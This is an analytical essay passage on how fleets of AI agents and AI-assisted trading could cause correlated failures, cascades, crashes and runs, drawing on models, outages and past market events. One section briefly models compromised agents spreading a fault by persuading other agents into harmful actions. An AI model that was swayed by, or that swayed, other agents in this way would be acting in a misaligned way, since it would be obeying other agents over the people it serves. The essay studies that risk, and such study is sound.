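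AI agents already show some of the behavior that contributes to a storm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes agents that duplicate an action because they don't know it has already succeeded. They do this because they are mistaken about what has happened, not because they expect congestion, but the duplicates add to the load in the same way. Agents may also be poor at repairing such failures. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain computer systems, agents reliably found what had triggered a simulated metastable failure but almost never found the hidden limit that sustained it. Some ended the failure anyway by correcting a setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the excess traffic.

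An operator could test whether expectations are sustaining an overload among AI agents by announcing that every agent will send only one copy of each request, while leaving the timers and capacity unchanged. If the agents follow fixed retry rules, the announcement will change nothing. But if they send duplicates because they expect the others to, and they believe the announcement, they will stop and the queue will clear.

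## Models and observations of deployed systems

Nobody can test a stock market or a banking system the way a server operator can, by announcing a new rule and watching whether the queue clears. To judge how AI agents might destabilise such a system, researchers rely on mathematical models and records of past events, few of which separate the effects of beliefs from other causes.

### Many agents on one model

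Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, model a fleet of agents that all run on the same AI model. Each agent makes its own errors, and occasionally a shared shock, such as a faulty update, affects all of them. In a large fleet, the separate errors average out, but the shared shock does not.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a shock has a 3 per cent chance of occurring and causes each agent 1 unit of harm, while separate errors cause each agent an average of 0.15. Expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. They also calculate *expected shortfall*, here the average harm in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases, so in a very large fleet the shortfall is 3/5 × 1 + 0.15, or 0.75, and adding more agents cannot lower it.

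Beliefs play no part in this result, because the agents do not forecast one another. Repairing the update solves the problem, just as correcting the time zone would for ten agents that had all misread it.

Nagaraj and Lee then let each agent's harm rise by a fraction λ of the average harm among the others. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.6, the shortfall rises from 0.75 to 1.875. The model still has only one solution, because each agent's harm rises by less than any increase in the others' average. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the model's straight-line response leaves no room for thresholds. The model therefore excludes belief-driven failures by assumption, so it provides no evidence against them.

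Their result about agents that defer more to one another under stress holds even if the agents share no model, so using different models doesn't help. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in a stressful state, average harm rises from 0.167 to 0.375, although the agents' own errors are no worse. Splitting the fleet into groups that interact separately and face independent conditions reduces the extra risk, but about a fifth of it remains even with 16 groups.

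The stressful state resembles a sunspot because it changes only how agents respond to each other. But these agents follow a fixed rule instead of choosing the best response to what they expect, and each state has a single outcome. Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that deference rises under stress, but no experiment has tested this yet.

### When cascades become critical

A fault can also spread from agent to agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of this, the outcome depends on β, the number of others that each compromised agent goes on to compromise on average. If β is below 1, outbreaks die out. If it is above 1, an outbreak may reach a large share S of the fleet, given by

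S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This share is 31 per cent when β is 1.2 and 80 per cent when β is 2. Agents that exchange messages can spread a fault through software links and by persuading one another. If each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through the links and another 0.4 through persuasion, β is 1.2. Adding the two figures is valid only if an agent persuaded into a harmful action can then spread the fault through both channels. An operator who secured the links to this level but overlooked persuasion might wrongly conclude that the fleet is safe.

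Another version tracks harmful events over time, and each event temporarily raises the rate of further ones. If an event triggers η others on average, the long-run rate is 1/(1 − η) times what it would be without triggering. At η = 0.9 the rate is ten times as high, and when η is 1 or more it has no finite limit. Dividing the fleet into isolated blocks lowers η.

Under the same conditions, a fleet above the threshold can have a small outbreak or a huge one, depending by chance on where the fault starts and which links pass it on. The two outcomes can look like two equilibria, but expecting an outbreak doesn't make an agent more likely to catch the fault. Neither the cascades nor the risk floor requires multiple equilibria. All the numbers are illustrative.

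### Forecasts that look accurate because traders follow them

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes what it predicts. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which many institutions trade on AI forecasts that share some of their errors. If the forecasts wrongly say that a sound company is in trouble, the institutions sell and its share price falls. The low price then harms the company, for example because lenders charge it more. In the model, a fraction of any gap between price and value carries over into the value. Meng and Chen estimate this fraction at 0.28, so a share worth 100 that trades at 90 is worth 97.2 a period later.

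A forecast of 90 will look correct to anyone who checks it against the price. But the company's value falls by only 28 per cent of the forecast's error, so the company is still worth much more than the forecast implied. Developers then retrain the AI on prices that its own forecasts have moved. Meng and Chen call the result a competence illusion. Fund managers see an impressive record, rely on the AI more and gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves.

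The size of the effect depends on

r = φρβ/λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals and λ′ is the effect of an order on the price. Feedback multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r). Meng and Chen put φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. This part of the model has only one equilibrium of the kind they solve for.

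Meng and Chen's account of how institutions come to adopt AI does need multiple equilibria. An institution adopts if the advantage exceeds its cost of switching. The advantage grows as others adopt, partly because widely followed forecasts look more accurate, and partly because a manager who departs from the crowd and does badly may be dismissed. When this career pressure is moderate, a low and a high level of adoption can both be stable. Institutions could then end up relying too much on similar models because each expects the rest to adopt them, which would be a belief-driven failure in the choice of tools. The sudden jump in adoption that Meng and Chen emphasise comes instead from a change in fundamentals, when career pressure grows so strong that low adoption stops being an equilibrium.

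They also claim that if people did not lose skill, adoption would fall back at the same level of career pressure at which it had jumped. This is hard to reconcile with two stable levels of adoption. If both are stable at the same pressure, a market that has moved to the high level should stay there when the pressure eases slightly, even if nobody has lost skill.

The estimates of risk depend heavily on the share of institutions that use AI. Meng and Chen infer a share of 0.70 from how similar investors' portfolios have become, not from a count of AI users. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study which found that AI drove the predictions and trading signals of only about 2.7 per cent of the hedge funds in its sample in 2023. If the share were 0.027 and the other estimates were unchanged, feedback would increase extreme losses by little more than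 1 per cent. The hedge-fund study uses a much stricter definition of AI use, so it probably understates AI's influence on trading. Even so, the gap between the two figures is large enough to change the estimated danger from serious to negligible.

Meng and Chen's evidence on crashes has a similar weakness. They observed daily returns, but their model generated the minute-by-minute figures, so those figures cannot confirm the model. In their simulation, AI use rose from 10 per cent of institutions to about 40 per cent over 20 years, well short of a market in which every institution uses the same AI model.

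### Crashes and runs put to the test

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A report by US securities and futures regulators describes how a fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The fund's program aimed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and so made the program sell faster.

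The recovery suggests that the market could have supported higher prices all along, which would meet the first condition for a belief-driven failure. It is doubtful that the second condition was met, because traders who sold early in expectation of a further fall were right for a few minutes, but those who sold at the bottom were wrong. The third is also doubtful, since the crash began with a large real sale. The selling program made no forecasts and would have continued whatever anyone believed, like a program that resends requests on a timer.

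Human depositors ran on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 after it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank. Most deposits were uninsured. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed both weak supervision and the bank's risk management.

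Depositors who expected the bank to fail were right, so the second condition holds. The first is uncertain because rising interest rates had reduced the market value of the bank's remaining bonds by nearly as much as its entire capital. If depositors had stayed, the bonds would eventually have paid in full, but the bank might have lost money for years while it waited. The third condition is also uncertain, because the announcement gave depositors bad news about the bank and at the same time let each of them know that the others had heard it.

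The run also affected USDC, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (Wen and Lau, 2025) explains that traders normally keep its price near a dollar by buying it when it is cheap and redeeming it. The issuer held about $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves at Silicon Valley Bank. Losing all of that would have left about 92 cents per token, yet the price fell below 90 cents over a weekend when holders could not freely redeem. It recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Holders may have sold because they expected others to sell, but they may also have feared for the issuer's money at other banks, and the guarantee removed both reasons.

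Computer trading can also respond to a mistake. Meng and Chen mention that a typographical error sent the shares of the ride-hailing company Lyft up by 67 per cent in after-hours trading. The company's prospects had not changed, and the price rose only because of false beliefs about its profits. It fell back once the company corrected the figure, whereas a correction would not have ended a self-fulfilling rise.

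*Decentralised finance* offers investments run by programs on a blockchain, some of which their developers market as AI agents. According to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), tokens linked to such agents peaked at about the same time and then lost 93 per cent of their value on average. The study attributes the rise to hype about AI. Some buyers may have bought only because they expected to resell at a higher price, but those who bought near the peak were wrong. People's beliefs, rather than the agents', again moved the price.

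As of December 2026, no published account of an incident among deployed AI agents appears to satisfy all three conditions.

### When the AI goes offline

The best field evidence that AI makes people trade alike comes from moments when it stopped working. He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. She compared each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for 2,340 stocks popular with small investors:

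| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Small investors' number of trades | −6.3% |
| Overall volatility | −9.0% |
| Market-wide part of volatility | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during outages. A single common factor explained 11.4 per cent of the variation in returns across the market, down from 17.0 per cent at normal times. Indirect measures of disagreement among investors rose. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so mistakes that would partly cancel out if investors made them separately become a risk for the whole market.

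The outages were unexpected and had nothing to do with the stocks, so they provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than a trend in portfolios does. But the study had no data on what investors asked, what ChatGPT answered or which investors used it. The evidence that they traded in the same direction is also weaker than the table might suggest. The balance between small investors' buying and selling became more volatile during outages, but its average size did not change significantly.

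Like the agents that acted on a shared identifier, ChatGPT's users could make similar trades without thinking about one another. CUHK Business School, however, quotes a Professor Wu, who studied investors' questions to an AI service, as saying that such tools echo existing market sentiment rather than drive trading independently. Wu adds that users who trust the answers might act on them together and push a price up. Singapore Management University describes a study that found more benefit than harm to the market, but it also could not observe how investors used ChatGPT.

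*AIDA* (2026) matched 5,868 AI outages with trading records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs compete for small price differences, and a related network called Base. During outages, developers released less new trading code, but the programs already in use traded as before. AI apparently helps write these programs but does not make their moment-to-moment decisions. If so, a sudden change in a model's answers would not affect programs already in use, although they might still share weaknesses that the model wrote into their code.

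In a study that NBER summarises, the returns of AI-driven hedge funds had an average pairwise correlation of 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. This is evidence against herding in ordinary conditions. The funds could still rush to sell together in a crisis, because funds that normally trade differently can all need cash on the same day.

### Why the record seldom settles the cause

Suppose the ten agents' shared service fails after working for months, and the log shows that all ten reserved capacity that morning. Each may have reserved because it had come to expect the others to. Or a hidden fault may have made failure certain, and the agents detected it, so each was right to reserve whatever the others did. The log would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the operator would have to know whether the service would have held if the agents had waited, which the log can't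 show because all ten reserved.

An engineer may be able to test the hardware to find out whether a system failed only because agents expected it to. For a bank or a company, the answer depends on what its assets would have been worth without the run, which even experts dispute afterwards. A better outcome the day before is weak evidence that beliefs alone caused the failure, because fundamentals may have changed overnight.

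Nagaraj and Lee argue that a fleet of agents can fail together because of a hidden common cause, a fault that spreads or a tendency to copy others. Totals for the whole fleet cannot show which of these is responsible, and collecting more of them would not help. They suggest varying which agents can contact one another, independently of how well the agents are doing, and comparing the results. Supervisors may also have seen only one fleet-wide failure to learn from, or none.

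Meng and Chen compared the spread of returns among funds to test two explanations for why funds sell in a crisis. If debt forces them to sell, they should sell at different speeds and their returns should diverge. If they share the same faulty signals, their returns should stay about as close as before. Between calm and stressful periods, the spread rose by 8 per cent among funds that reported using AI and by 41 per cent among the others. The smaller rise could be due to chance. This favours shared signals as the explanation for the AI users, though the data are quarterly and cover few crises. The result does not show whether these funds would also have sold on accurate signals because they expected one another to sell.

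### What regulators are warning about

According to Gong, the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators internationally), the Bank for International Settlements and the OECD have warned about correlated model behaviour and dependence on the same outside suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, amplifying shocks. Gong cites several such statements as warnings about herding caused by generative AI. He attributes this herding to many people using one central tool rather than to people imitating each other.

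These warnings are mainly about common exposure. Firms that act alike in a crisis might be selling because each expects the others to sell, but the warnings would be just as valid if no firm considered what the others might do.

Shared model flaws and self-fulfilling runs call for different remedies. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, which reduces the damage from a shared flaw. Meng and Chen propose stress tests in which many institutions receive the same extreme signal. Such a test could miss a run among agents that have different models and accurate information, each withdrawing because it expects the others to. To detect that danger, a supervisor would have to change what the agents expect of one another and hold everything else constant.

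### Trading halts

Many exchanges stop trading when prices fall too far. In the 2010 crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause did not change the value of the underlying companies, but it interrupted the selling and gave buyers time to respond. It could therefore have worked even if self-fulfilling expectations did not contribute to the crash.

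Trading halts can also hasten the selling they are meant to stop. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a paper on AI wealth advisers that might all sell at once, cites a 1994 analysis by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. He showed that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which can make price swings larger.

For example, suppose an exchange closes for the day once prices have fallen by 7 per cent, and they have already fallen by 5. Several funds need cash by the evening. Each fund loses 2 if it sells now instead of waiting for a recovery, and 5 if the exchange closes before it sells. A fund should therefore sell now if it thinks the chance of a closure is above 40 per cent. If enough funds sell, they cause the closure they feared. If they all wait, prices recover and every fund does better. Both outcomes are equilibria, and without the closure rule each fund could have waited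 for the recovery.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this pattern. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. On two days in the same week, prices reached the second limit within minutes of the first pause ending, and the authorities suspended the rule after four days. Investors also had reasons to worry about the economy, so the episode does not prove that the rule caused the rush to sell.

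The danger in the example comes from the length of the closure. If a short pause cost a fund only 1, selling early at a cost of 2 would never make sense, whatever it expected the other funds to do. The length matters more for AI agents that run on the same model, because they may all estimate the chance of a closure at just over 40 per cent and sell together.

Slowing trading without stopping it has its own risks. In Meng and Chen's simulation, a speed limit on trading made the market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them. Requiring institutions to keep some human judgement in their decisions worked better and reduced volatility by 26 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee add that no intervention during a crisis can prevent harm from an irreversible action once an agent has taken it. For example, a pause cannot recall a payment that has already gone through.
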